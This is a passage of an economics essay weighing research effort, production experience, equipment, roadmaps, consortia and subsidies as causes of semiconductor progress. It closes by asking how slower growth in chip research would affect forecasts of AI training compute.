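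Causation can also run from cost to production. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned climate economists about learning curves partly for this reason. Suppose that experience has no effect and research alone cuts the cost of a chip at a continuous rate of 30% a year. Suppose also that each 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%, and that demand would grow by 10% a year at constant prices. Production then grows by 2 × 30% + 10%, or 70% a year. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will find a b of 30/70, or 0.43, and conclude that cost falls by 26% with each doubling of output, which is an ordinary learning rate for chips even though no learning took place in this example.

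### What happened when production stopped growing smoothly

To separate the effects of experience from those of time, researchers need an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American arms production during the Second World War. Military needs drove demand, and output rose sharply and then dropped. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, started in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling throughout.

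Lafond and colleagues related changes in cost to changes in cumulative production and a time trend, which is a constant rate of improvement that doesn't depend on output. The time trend accounted for 33% of the fall in labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles, 60% of the fall in unit costs for 523 military products, and 54% of the fall in contract prices. They attributed the rest to experience. The result for contract prices is fragile, because the effect of experience disappeared when they let each category of contract have its own time trend.

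This is good evidence that experience can lower costs and isn't merely a by-product of rising demand, but it is less clear what that experience consisted of. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly R&D figures for each product, and they say their method can't distinguish learning on the job from research that grew along with production. Wartime factories also mostly built fixed designs. Boeing had made only 134 of its 6,981 B-17 bombers when it settled on the main design. Chip companies make progress by replacing the design every few years, so we can't assume that the wartime split of roughly half and half applies to them.

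### Learning in chip factories

The best direct evidence on chips concerns DRAM, the main type of computer memory. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) uses each company's quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. It finds that cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and that a company learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one.

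An older figure of 28% is still common, but it rests on much less evidence. Irwin and Klenow traced it through a government report to a 1979 calculation that compared the average price of integrated circuits with the total number produced from 1964 to 1975. That calculation controlled for nothing else, so it is open to the same error as the example above. Even 20% may be high. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM makers, found smaller learning effects once it allowed for companies making several products at once.

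Learning in a chip factory mostly means raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a generation, as many as 90% of chips can be faulty, but with experience that share can fall below 10%. The savings are large, since yield accounted for about 80% of the cost of making one type of DRAM in 1982.

But a working chip of a given generation has the same number of transistors whether it comes from the first batch or the thousandth. Experience could explain Moore's law only if what a company learned from making one generation helped it make the next. Irwin and Klenow found this effect in only two of the seven generations, and it was weak. Experience is therefore a serious alternative to research as an explanation for falling prices, but a much weaker one for rising transistor counts.

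It can raise counts in one way, by lowering the rate of defects, which makes larger chips affordable. Moore credited larger chips with a factor of about 20 in the growth up to 1975.

The case for experience looks stronger if Z counts transistors instead of chips, but that is partly circular, because the progress that experience is supposed to explain also raises the transistor count. A company that sells the same number of chips every year doubles its yearly output of transistors every two years just because each chip holds more of them.

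Experience and research also overlap. A production run generates information about what went wrong, and somebody has to analyse it. Irwin and Klenow note that yields may not rise without attention from managers, and TSMC counts some of its work on yields as R&D. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of the chemical industry that found the tightest link between experience and cost in products that had their own R&D projects. High volumes make it worth paying engineers to improve a process. In that case experience works through research effort, and crediting it separately would count the engineers' work twice.

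Progress made before a product goes on sale can help separate the effect of production experience from other causes, because that experience is then close to zero. Lafond and colleagues mention research that found substantial progress at that stage in other technologies. For chips, one could measure how much of each gain in density engineers had already achieved on test wafers before volume production started. An ordinary slump in the chip market is less informative and won't settle the question, because one bad year barely changes cumulative production, which is a sum over many years.

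### Computers that help design computers

Engineers design and simulate each generation of chips on computers that use the previous generation. Better tools should let each engineer achieve more, so they may account for some of the progress that the calculations attribute to additional people.

Suppose that better computers multiply the output of research by A^κ (kappa), and that with unchanged tools progress would get harder at a rate δ (delta). Then:

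growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^κ × A^(−δ)

The two powers of A combine, so β = δ − κ. An estimated β of 0.19 might mean that tools don't matter, or that δ is 0.5 and better tools offset 0.31 of it. The historical record fits both equally well. The base calculation gives 53% either way, because engineers in an industry with constant effort would have had worse chips and therefore worse tools, and β already accounts for both.

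Better computers therefore increase the effect of research effort rather than acting as a separate cause of progress. Design software is the exception. If chip companies' suppliers wrote it, their research belongs in S but is missing from the data. If the methods came from university computer scientists who would have found them anyway, they belong in μ.

Some people go further and argue that computing sets the pace, because each generation needs a certain amount of simulation and engineers can't start the next one until faster machines arrive. The end of rapid growth in clock rates around 2004 is a partial test. If chip design had depended on the speed of a single processor, progress in transistor counts should have slowed soon afterwards, but it carried on. Engineers may have split their simulations between many machines, so the test doesn't rule out a limit on total computing. But a company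 facing that limit could buy more computers, so one would expect computing to take up a large share of its R&D budget.

The time engineers spend waiting for simulations gives another bound. If simulations take up 30% of a project's duration, infinitely fast computers would shorten the project by 30%, which speeds up design by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. This estimate leaves out designs that nobody would attempt without simulation, so it understates what computers have contributed since 1971. It is a better guide to what slightly faster computers would add.

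### Laboratory equipment and factories

Computers are only one kind of research equipment. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk added a stock of research equipment and other R&D capital to the idea production function for the American economy. From 1968 to 2014, this capital grew by 3.4% a year, while the number of people in research grew by 2.1% a year.

Growiec and colleagues then estimated how easily equipment and researchers can replace each other. They found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. At 0.7, laboratories raise the ratio of equipment to researchers by only 0.7% when equipment becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. Any value below 1 makes each input essential. If the elasticity is 0.75 and wages and equipment each make up half the cost, doubling the number of researchers with the same equipment raises research input by 39%, and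 even an unlimited number of researchers could raise it no more than eightfold. With an elasticity of 1, the value implied by weighting inputs by cost share, doubling researchers raises research input by a similar 41%, but there is no ceiling.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that finding ideas takes more sophisticated equipment than it used to, and that the supply of this equipment has held research back, so ideas have not simply become harder to find. Their evidence covers the whole economy and is weak in places. They measure ideas by patent applications, and their main measure of research labour includes occupations such as dentists and pharmacists because no survey records who does research. They also try a narrower list. Still, their explanation fits chips well, since much of TSMC's R&D budget seems to go on things other than pay.

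S, Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort, already includes what laboratories spend on machines. Equipment is therefore an alternative explanation to a larger headcount, but not to a rise in S. However, S leaves out the continued use of machines bought in earlier years. If the stock of equipment grew faster than R&D spending, total research input rose by more than the eighteenfold increase in S.

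Export controls could help separate the contribution of engineers from that of equipment. If a government stops a company from buying the latest lithography machines but the company keeps its engineers and budget, any slowdown that follows shows how far engineers can make up for missing equipment.

Most of a factory's cost is for production rather than research. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the rule of thumb that the price of a new chip factory doubles every four years. That is about 17% a year, although prices have at times risen more slowly. The number of transistors on a chip quadruples over four years, so if a new factory costs twice as much and makes the same number of chips, the factory cost per transistor still halves.

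A more expensive factory doesn't by itself contain a better design, so factory spending can't explain Moore's law in the way that experience might. The higher price is largely a result of progress, because finer features need more elaborate machines. But it also limits progress, because a new process is worth developing only if some company can afford to build the factory for it. Research effort therefore produces less progress where capital is scarce. It would be useful to compare companies that had similar new processes ready but different access to finance.

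### Discoveries in other fields

Advances in optics, chemistry and materials science are the best candidates for the trend μ. To the extent that they would have happened without the chip industry's growth, they explain some of the progress that would otherwise be credited to the added researchers, and the 38% in the table is closer to the truth than the 53%.

Outside discoveries don't replace chip researchers, though. The trend multiplies S^λ in the equation because somebody has to turn a discovery about light or crystals into a working process. An outside discovery is therefore worth more to an industry with 18 times as many people to use it.

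Some of the discoveries may not be independent either. A laboratory that studies how to focus very short wavelengths of light may be funded because chip companies want finer patterns. If so, its budget should count as research effort, and part of the apparent trend would not have occurred without the industry's growth. The rest came from scientists whose numbers also increased, so it is still a result of research in a wider sense, and it may slow when science as a whole stops growing.

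To estimate μ, one could look for technologies that use the same outside science but had different histories of research effort. Solar cells and display panels, for example, share many materials and methods with chips. If all three became easier to improve in the same years, regardless of their own research budgets, that would suggest a common outside source. One could also date discoveries that clearly did not depend on chip research funding and check whether chip research became more productive a few years later.

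### Roadmaps and targets

Nothing in the idea production function explains why Moore's law held steady at 35% for decades, when research effort, outside science and production experience all had good and bad years. One explanation is that the industry aimed for this rate. Companies planned their products around the next doubling, and from the 1990s they published shared roadmaps that listed which problems suppliers had to solve by which year. A maker of chip-printing machines would lose customers if it fell behind this schedule and find no buyers ready if it got ahead.

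If firms choose research effort to hit a target growth rate g*, the equation runs in the other direction:

S = (g*/α)^(1/λ) × A^(β/λ)

In this case, effort depends on how hard the next step is. Similarly, when the weather gets steadily colder, a house with a thermostat burns more fuel every month while the indoor temperature stays the same. Someone who looks only at the fuel and temperature records will find that fuel has no effect on temperature. A regression of chip progress on research effort could likewise give a λ of zero even if the true value were 1. Steady growth is therefore no evidence that the added researchers were useless, and under a strict target we would expect steady growth if they were necessary.

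Targets affect progress mainly by influencing how much research companies pay for. A roadmap can also make the same research effort more productive, if it keeps ten companies from separately solving the same problem or gets new materials and machines ready at the same time. Expectations would be a competing explanation only if they produced progress without additional work, and it is hard to see how they could.

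Changes of target could help distinguish the effect of research effort from that of coordination. The move from three-year to two-year generations in the mid-1990s raised the growth rate of density from shrinking alone by half. To produce that speedup, research effort at a given level of technology had to rise by half if λ is 1, or by a factor of 2.25 if λ is 0.5. If better coordination caused the speedup, effort need not have risen faster than before. Checking this would require yearly R&D data from the years just before the change, and measured growth in density in place of the assumed 35%.

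### Revenue that pays for research

Better chips sell in greater numbers, and companies such as TSMC base their research budgets partly on sales. Research effort may therefore have risen because chips improved.

Suppose that research has no effect and transistor counts grow by 35% a year for some other reason. Suppose also that each doubling of the count raises the industry's revenue by 14% relative to wages, and that companies always spend the same share of revenue on research. Research effort then grows by 6.8% a year. Dividing 35% by 6.8% gives the familiar 5.1, but here the figure reflects only how buyers respond to better chips, since research has no effect on the chips.

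Such an extreme case is implausible for chips, because someone had to do the engineering. A milder version is almost certainly true. Revenue from one generation pays for the development of the next, which makes it hard to tell from the two trends how much the research achieved. This biases estimates of λ. It doesn't alter the calculation for constant effort once λ is known, because that calculation estimates what would have happened if S had not grown, whatever made it grow. If companies had paid out the extra revenue as dividends, the progress that depended on it would still have been lost.

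The feedback matters more for forecasting. Research effort that depends on revenue will slow when sales do, while a lucky breakthrough can raise revenue, which pays for more research and prolongs the breakthrough's effect.

Timing can help show whether research drives progress or progress drives research spending. A company can raise its research budget within a year of a good result, but a new process takes several years to reach the market. If changes in R&D predict density some years later, after allowing for past progress, research probably had an effect. This test can still mislead if firms spend more because they expect a good generation of chips. The safest evidence would come from changes in research effort with a cause unrelated to those expectations, such as a new tax credit or a government grant.

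## Evidence from firms, subsidies and research consortia

When a grant or tax credit changes one company's research effort but not its rivals', the rivals give some idea of what would have happened without it. A single worldwide trend has no such comparison group. The chip industry has had research consortia, subsidies, a long rivalry between two processor makers and a well-known failure by its biggest spender, and economists have studied several of these closely. Most of their results concern the spending or costs of particular firms, so it takes extra steps to infer λ, the exponent that sets how strongly research effort affects the rate of progress.

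### What a comparison between firms can identify

An ideal experiment would need many chip industries that start with the same technology and cannot buy each other's machines or hire each other's engineers. Researchers would choose half of them at random, double their research effort and measure transistor density in every industry each year. At first, progress in the chosen industries would be 2^λ times as fast as in the others, which would give λ. Their advantage in growth rate would then shrink as they reached harder problems, and the speed at which it shrank would give β.

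Firms benefit both from their own research and from copying other firms' results. Suppose there are ten similar firms, and a 10% increase in one firm's research raises its own annual rate of progress by 2 percentage points and that of each other firm by 0.5 points. If one firm receives a grant for 10% more research, comparing it with the others gives an effect of 1.5 points. But if all ten expand their research by 10%, each gains 2 + 9 × 0.5 = 6.5 points, so the comparison misses more than three quarters of the effect.

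The comparison can also overstate the gain from an expansion by all the firms. If they compete for the same scarce engineers, one firm's expansion might slow each of the others by 0.1 points. The comparison then gives 2.1 points, but if all ten firms expanded, each would gain only 1.1 points.

Moore's law also tracks the best chips in the world, so a subsidy that helps a lagging firm catch up may greatly improve that firm's chips without advancing the frontier.

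### Sematech and duplicated research

In 1987, when Japanese companies were taking market share from American ones, a group of American chip companies set up a research consortium called Sematech. It had 14 members and a budget of about $200 million a year, of which the US government paid just under half. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Sematech tested equipment and developed manufacturing methods, but made no chips for sale. Its early aim was to narrow the lines on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns.

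Joint research could have raised Sematech members' R&D spending if they had previously avoided projects whose benefits would leak to competitors, or lowered it if they had been paying for the same experiments. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tried to find out which effect was larger. They used the accounts of 71 American firms, including six Sematech members, from 1970 to 1993 to compare members' R&D as a share of sales with that of other firms. Their regression controlled for permanent differences between firms, good and bad years in the industry, the firm's age and its R&D share in the previous year.

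Sematech membership appeared to lower the ratio of R&D spending to sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. If the reduction was 1.4 points, members spent $300 million less in 1991 than they would have without Sematech, which cut the whole sample's R&D by 9%. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mainly saved money by sharing results.

The $300 million fall in members' research spending counts their payments to the consortium, which were about $100 million at most, as research spending. Their spending on their own research therefore fell by $300 million to $400 million. If they still learned as much as before, each dollar Sematech spent replaced $1.50 to $2 of separate research.

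Nobody knows whether they did learn as much. Labour productivity at member firms grew by 9.6% a year before 1988 and by 13.1% afterwards, while growth at other firms slipped from 9.2% to 8.9%. Productivity at individual firms fluctuates so much that the regressions could not confirm that Sematech was responsible for the difference. Estimates of the effect of membership range from −0.4 to 5.8 percentage points a year, with standard errors of about four or five points. Irwin and Klenow call these results uninformative. Without a reliable measure of output, the fall in spending could mean efficient sharing or simply less research.

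The fall in spending is itself uncertain. Flamm and Wang reran the regressions on the original data in *SEMATECH Revisited* and could not reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the labels on two sets of estimates, and one effect reported as −1.04 percentage points was actually −0.01. Another estimate, which gives larger firms more weight, did hold up at −1.53 points and still implies a saving of about $300 million. The sample was also a poor match for the question. Only 11 of the 71 firms made a broad range of chips, including all six members, and 12 others did not make or design semiconductors.

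Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. The estimates became less stable, and the standard errors were still large. They cautiously conclude that Sematech reduced its members' R&D somewhat, but they dispute that a reduction shows why firms joined. If two companies must each complete three preliminary projects before starting their own products, sharing the cost of those projects may make it worthwhile to develop products that were previously too expensive. Sharing can therefore either raise or lower total research.

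Non-members are also a flawed comparison group because Sematech affected them too. Equipment makers could sell the machines they developed with its help to non-members, at first after a year's delay and later sooner. The regression cannot separate any benefit to non-members from the industry's good years. Sematech's 1992 plan aimed to shorten the time between chip generations, but the whole industry moved to two-year generations soon afterwards, which leaves no unaffected firms to compare.

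The exponent λ depends on how the share of duplicated research changes as total research grows, so even a reliable estimate of the duplication that Sematech removed would not be enough to calculate it. If firms always waste 30% of their research on repeating each other's work, doubling total research still doubles the useful research, and λ is 1. The exponent falls below 1 only if the wasted share rises as research grows.

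Sharing also affects measured research effort, because it lowers spending but may not reduce useful work. The error is probably small. If sharing had saved the world's chip industry 9% of its research spending by 2014 and nothing in 1971, useful effort would have risen about 20-fold instead of 18-fold, and r, the return to research, would fall from 5.1 to 5.0.

### Intel with and without AMD

Evidence from the rivalry between Intel and AMD links research more closely to technical progress, because buyers can test a processor's speed. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses quarterly data on the two companies' prices, sales, costs and processor speeds from 1993 to 2004. The performance of the fastest processors doubled roughly every seven quarters. AMD spent about a quarter as much on R&D as Intel, yet from 1999 it sold processors that were about as good and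 sometimes better.

Goettler and Gordon never observed a market without AMD, so they built a model of the processor market. In the model, Intel and AMD each set a price and a research budget every quarter, and research either improves a company's processor by 20% or fails. Buyers decide whether to upgrade or keep the computer they have. Goettler and Gordon chose seven of the model's parameters so that the simulated average prices, market shares, R&D budgets and rates of improvement came close to the real ones. They then removed AMD and simulated the market again.

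| Simulated market | Industry R&D per quarter | Share of quarters in which the best processor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | 59.9% |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 62.4% |
| Planner who maximizes total benefit to firms and buyers | $6,672 million | 86.9% |

Processors would improve 4.2% faster if Intel had no competition from AMD. Because processors don't wear out, a monopolist has to compete with the ones it has already sold, and it can charge about 50% more when it persuades people to upgrade. The result depends on how strong these two incentives are. If enough new buyers entered the market, a monopolist would need fewer upgrades and would improve its processors more slowly than two competitors would.

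In the model, Intel without AMD spends twice as much on R&D as the two companies do together, but makes only 4.2% more progress. Taken at face value, these figures imply a λ of about 0.06. But part of Intel's extra spending only makes up for the loss of AMD's research, which produces almost twice as much per dollar as Intel's.

A single company's response to its own budget is a better guide. If x is its quarterly R&D in millions of dollars, the model sets:

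chance of an improvement = a × x / (1 + a × x)

For Intel, a is about 0.001. Spending $1,500 million gives a 60% chance of an improvement, and doubling that raises the chance to 75%. For a small change in spending, the percentage change in the chance is (1 − the chance) times the percentage change in spending. At a 60% chance, λ is therefore 0.4, the same value that Erdil and colleagues found for a chess program.

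The match is weak evidence because this λ follows from the assumed step size. Goettler and Gordon chose 20% partly so the model could reproduce Moore's law with improvements in 40% to 60% of quarters. With 44% steps, the same average progress would require improvements in only 30% of quarters, and λ would be 0.7. Their data are not enough to determine which step size is right.

The model estimates how much easier it is to follow than to lead. A company whose processor is one step behind the best gets about four times as much from each R&D dollar as it would at the frontier, and a company four steps behind gets about eight times as much. This advantage explains how AMD kept up on a quarter of Intel's budget, helped by agreements that let the two companies use each other's patents. It also means that adding up firms' progress would overstate the industry's. Each company improves its processor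 in about 60% of quarters, but the industry as a whole also advances in only about 60%, since many of the improvements only close a gap.

Spillovers of this size also affect the main result. When Goettler and Gordon simulated two equal competitors and cut the advantage of following to 40% of its estimated value, the competitors made progress 11% faster than the monopolist. When they removed the advantage entirely, the weaker company eventually gave up and progress slowed. The formal test rejects the model, which they say is usual for models of this kind, so their estimate of the spillover is better treated as a rough figure.

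### Intel and TSMC at 10 nanometres

Intel's next trouble came from a company that did not design processors at all. Intel had planned to introduce its 10-nanometre generation around 2016 but didn't produce it in large volumes until 2019. TSMC had by then been making its 7-nanometre chips in volume since 2018. Despite the different names, the two generations packed transistors about equally densely. (The names stopped describing any actual length on the chip long ago.)

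In 2016, Intel spent nearly $13 billion on R&D and TSMC spent $2.2 billion. In 2019, Intel spent $13.4 billion and TSMC spent just under $3 billion. Dividing these figures by the same wage to estimate the number of effective researchers would give Intel four to six times as many as TSMC, even though TSMC overtook it.

Much of that difference comes from the kind of work each company did. Bown and Wang (2024) list the separation of design from manufacturing among the main traits of the modern chip industry. Intel's budget paid for designing processors and other products as well as for manufacturing research, whereas TSMC's customers paid for their own design work. TSMC could have matched Intel's spending on manufacturing research only if Intel devoted less than about a fifth of its budget to that research. That is possible, but we can't confirm it from the companies' totals.

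Intel had also tried to increase density by an unusually large amount in one step. A research programme that aims too high can take years of skilled work and deliver nothing on time, and S includes all of that work. The work isn't pure waste, because when nobody knows which approach will succeed, several companies trying different ones make it more likely that somebody will. If two independent teams each have a 60% chance of solving a problem within a given period, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. Doubling the number of teams therefore raises the chance of progress by 40%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5, even though neither team did anything wrong.

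The case is a good reason to distrust estimates based on one company, such as the r of 2.6 for Intel alone. It is much weaker evidence against the worldwide total, since leaving Intel out would raise r only from 5.1 to 5.8.

### Research that chipmakers buy

TSMC and Intel both depend on machines that other companies develop. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai treats these machines as the source of progress. In his model, a processor company improves its chips by repeatedly replacing its equipment with better machines from suppliers, and its main decision is when to switch. He uses the model to explain why processors improved faster between 1990 and 2000.

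If Pillai is right, comparing chipmakers can miss the most important research. When a supplier sells an improved machine to every leading chipmaker, they all advance together, so the effect of the supplier's research doesn't appear in the differences between them. Goettler and Gordon acknowledge that progress in equipment contributes to innovation in processors, but assume that its contribution is constant over time. Their λ therefore describes what a processor company adds to the machines it can buy.

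Specialised suppliers can also reduce duplication. Suppose five chipmakers each spend $1 billion developing their own version of a machine, and then a supplier takes over the job for $2 billion and sells to all five. Measured research effort falls by $3 billion, yet the chipmakers may end up with a better machine. If the industry moved in this direction after 1971, the eighteenfold rise in measured effort understates the growth in useful research. The size of this effect is hard to establish. In a study of how specialised toolmakers emerged, Pillai considers explanations such as the fear of losing intellectual property and the advantage of being close to customers, but says the historical data for a quantitative analysis are "perhaps impossible to get".

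Sematech's shift towards supporting suppliers offers a small test. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. Three members left, complaining that it had strayed from its original purpose. Flamm and Wang looked at whether suppliers that took part spent a larger share of sales on R&D. Most of their estimates were positive, but none was precise enough to rule out zero. They had no measure of whether the suppliers' machines improved.

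### Subsidies and knowledge that crosses borders

Governments have supported chip companies since the industry's early days, and differences between countries might offer the variation that firms do not. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, first had to work out how large the subsidies were, since many governments do not publish them. They combined historical sources and a database of policy announcements with a model of chip manufacturing, which they estimated from confidential industry data for 2004 to 2019. They infer a subsidy when a country's costs are lower than other factors in the model can explain, so anything the model omits that makes production cheaper throughout a country would also count as a subsidy.

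They found a learning rate of around 22% from production, and strong evidence that experience in one country lowers costs in others. When they left out these international spillovers, learning appeared much weaker, which is the same error as in the example of the ten firms. A study that compares a subsidised country with the rest of the world would miss the part of the benefit that the rest of the world shares.

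The results concern the cost of making chips, so they do not show how much research adds to density, but they help to explain why similar policies can have different outcomes. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. China followed policies much like those of other Asian economies, and its support was not unusually large for the size of its market, but it had less access to foreign technology and has struggled to reach the frontier. China is only one case, and it lacks foreign machines as well as foreign know-how, so this evidence is weak. Still, it suggests that a given amount of research spending does not produce the same progress everywhere.

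The American CHIPS Act of 2022 is a less promising test than its size suggests. According to NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry*, it provided tens of billions of dollars in grants and loans for factories and research, along with tax credits for new plants. A factory in Arizona that runs a process already in use in Taiwan increases production without improving the best chips. Measuring the act's return to research would require separating the research money from the rest and tracking its effect on density or cost per transistor some years later, rather than counting new plants and jobs.

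Engineers who move between countries may spread more knowledge than any subsidy does. Goldberg and colleagues name hiring across borders as a likely source of the spillovers, although they cannot distinguish it in their data from licensing, joint research or foreign investment. A study could follow engineers from a leading manufacturer to a lagging one and check whether the new employer's next process improved more than expected. It would also have to measure how much the old employer slowed down without them, because the net effect on worldwide progress is the new employer's gain minus the old employer's loss.

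## What slower growth in research effort would do to compute forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress start from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. For the leading language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Chips have improved much more slowly, and most of the growth has come from AI companies buying more of them and running them for longer. Slower chip research would therefore hardly be noticeable while the spending boom lasts. It would matter a great deal after the boom ends, and some forecasts extend decades beyond that point.

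### Three sources of growth in training compute

Training compute is roughly the product of three things:

training compute = spending on chips × calculations per second per dollar × length of the training run

(The formula leaves out the share of a chip's capacity that a training run actually uses. Epoch AI found a slight upward trend in that share, but from only 22 models.)

When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add up. Fivefold annual growth is a continuous rate of ln 5, or 161% a year. *GATE* starts price-performance growth at 27.5% a year, about a sixth of the total. Training runs have become 1.53 times as long each year since 2018, which accounts for about a quarter. The rest must come from spending.

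Hardware plays a larger part in a newer estimate. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor with *GATE*'s price-performance | Share of growth | Yearly factor with Epoch AI's price-performance | Share of growth |
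|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 2.5 | 56% | 2.2 | 49% |
| Length of training runs | 1.53 | 26% | 1.53 | 26% |
| Price-performance | 1.32 | 17% | 1.49 | 25% |

The split is approximate because the figures come from different periods, but it is consistent with the reported growth in training costs. A company that pays for chips by the hour pays for both more chips and longer runs, so its costs should grow by the product of the first two rows, a factor of 3.8 or 3.4 a year. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

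The 49% figure is a weak basis for a long-term forecast because most of the measured growth comes from one change in chip generation. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 27.5% figure is closer to the longer record for 32-bit speed per dollar.

Growth in speed per chip would overstate the gain in performance per dollar. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as its 2016 P100 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose only 37-fold.

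The two larger sources of growth will probably run out first. A training run can become so long that a rival who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, finishes sooner. Epoch AI estimates that growth in run length could end around 2027. (Slower chip progress would weaken this limit a little, since there would be less to gain by waiting.)

Spending on compute can keep growing for a while, but not indefinitely. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take it from about $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion, or more than 2% of today's world output. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that existing trends can continue until 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. Construction times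 may also limit the pace of growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years.

If chip research slows and the growth rate of price-performance halves for four years, the same budget will then buy 42% less computing than it otherwise would have. While training compute grows fivefold a year, companies make up that loss in about four months. Once better chips are the only source of growth, making up the loss takes two years, even if price-performance is growing at its old rate again.

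### How forecasts treat hardware

The simplest forecasts assume a fixed trend in the price of computing. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI system as capable as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median date was 2050. One of her inputs was the time it takes for the price of computing to halve. A forecast like this doesn't model how research affects the price, so anyone who expects research effort to level off has to change the halving time by hand.

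In Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, price-performance depends on past R&D spending. The model also assumes that growth from buying more chips will run out. Davidson first made a simpler calculation without AI automation, in which the largest training run's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows about fivefold a year. That falls to about 2.5-fold a year once a single run can no longer take a growing share of the world's AI chips.

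*GATE* uses the same kind of equation and adds a ceiling on hardware efficiency. An imaginary planner divides the economy's money between consumption, chips, research and other investment to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner would keep funding research through a slump, when chip companies whose budgets depend on last year's sales would cut back. An optional setting lowers research spending to reflect the benefits that firms can't capture. Unlike simpler forecasts, the model also accounts for the time it takes to replace chips. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, but better hardware helps only as companies buy new chips, so a slowdown in hardware research takes longer to affect the total stock of computing.

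The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate AI research. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) does not model hardware research and instead takes a projection of the leading company's compute as an input. The project's earlier scenario used AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, in which the world's AI compute grew 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it grew 1.5-fold a year, so that the company's compute grew 3.4-fold a year until December 2027. The new projection grows more slowly, which, together with slower growth in the company's workforce, pushed the forecast date for a superhuman programmer about a year later.

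This treatment does little harm to the middle of the project's forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his median for fully automated coding at 2032, when spending may still be the main source of compute growth. But he also put a 10% chance on a date after 2085. Extending a compute series that far requires a strong assumption about chip progress, whether or not anyone has considered the research behind it.

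Slower growth in compute may also slow the improvement of algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of software task they can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, more compute lets researchers train larger systems and run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

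On a steady path of such a model, the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If compute growth fell from 161% to 27.5% a year and stayed there, the horizon's doubling time would eventually rise from seven months to about three and a half years. This assumes that AI systems do not speed up algorithm research enough to offset the slower compute growth.

### Ten and twenty years without growth in effort

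Davidson's value of 5.2 for r, the return to research, is uncertain, but with λ set to 1 we can use it to estimate how much a slowdown in the growth of research effort could matter.

Keeping price-performance growing at 27.5% a year requires effort to grow by 27.5% ÷ 5.2, or 5.3% a year. If effort stops growing, the formula for constant effort gives:

price-performance after t years = (1 + 0.053t)^5.2

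After ten years, price-performance has risen about 9-fold, compared with 16-fold on the old trend. After twenty years, it has risen 43-fold instead of 245-fold. The next table adds other paths of research effort and other parameters. Every row starts from growth of 27.5% a year.

| Research effort | λ | r | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years | Growth rate after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
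| Grows by 5.3% a year | 1 | 5.2 | 16-fold | 245-fold | 27.5% |
| Grows by 2% a year | 1 | 5.2 | 11-fold | 76-fold | 18% |
| Constant | 1 | 5.2 | 9-fold | 43-fold | 13% |
| Shrinks by 2% a year | 1 | 5.2 | 8-fold | 26-fold | 10% |
| Constant | 0.4 | 5.2 | 12-fold | 98-fold | 19% |
| Constant, after growing by 11% a year | 1 | 2.5 | 6-fold | 18-fold | 9% |

The loss is easier to judge as a delay. With constant effort and the first set of parameters, chips reach the 16-fold gain after 13 years instead of 10, and the 245-fold gain after 35 or 36 years instead of 20. The three-year delay probably matters little in a ten-year forecast, because other errors are larger, but the delay of 15 or 16 years is too long to leave out of a forecast for the 2040s or later.

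The last two rows vary the uncertain parameters. A lower λ makes the slowdown milder. The final row uses the growth in effort inferred from TSMC's accounts. If the whole industry's effort has grown that fast, past progress took more additional research than Davidson assumed, and a halt in that growth would slow progress more.

Shrinking effort differs from constant effort in the very long run. If effort falls by 2% a year for ever, total future research is finite, so price-performance levels off at about 830 times its starting value, even without a physical limit.

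All these figures count from when the change reaches the market. New chips take years to develop, so prices would look normal for a while after research effort stopped growing, and a forecaster who watched only prices would notice the slowdown late.

### If spending on chips levels off

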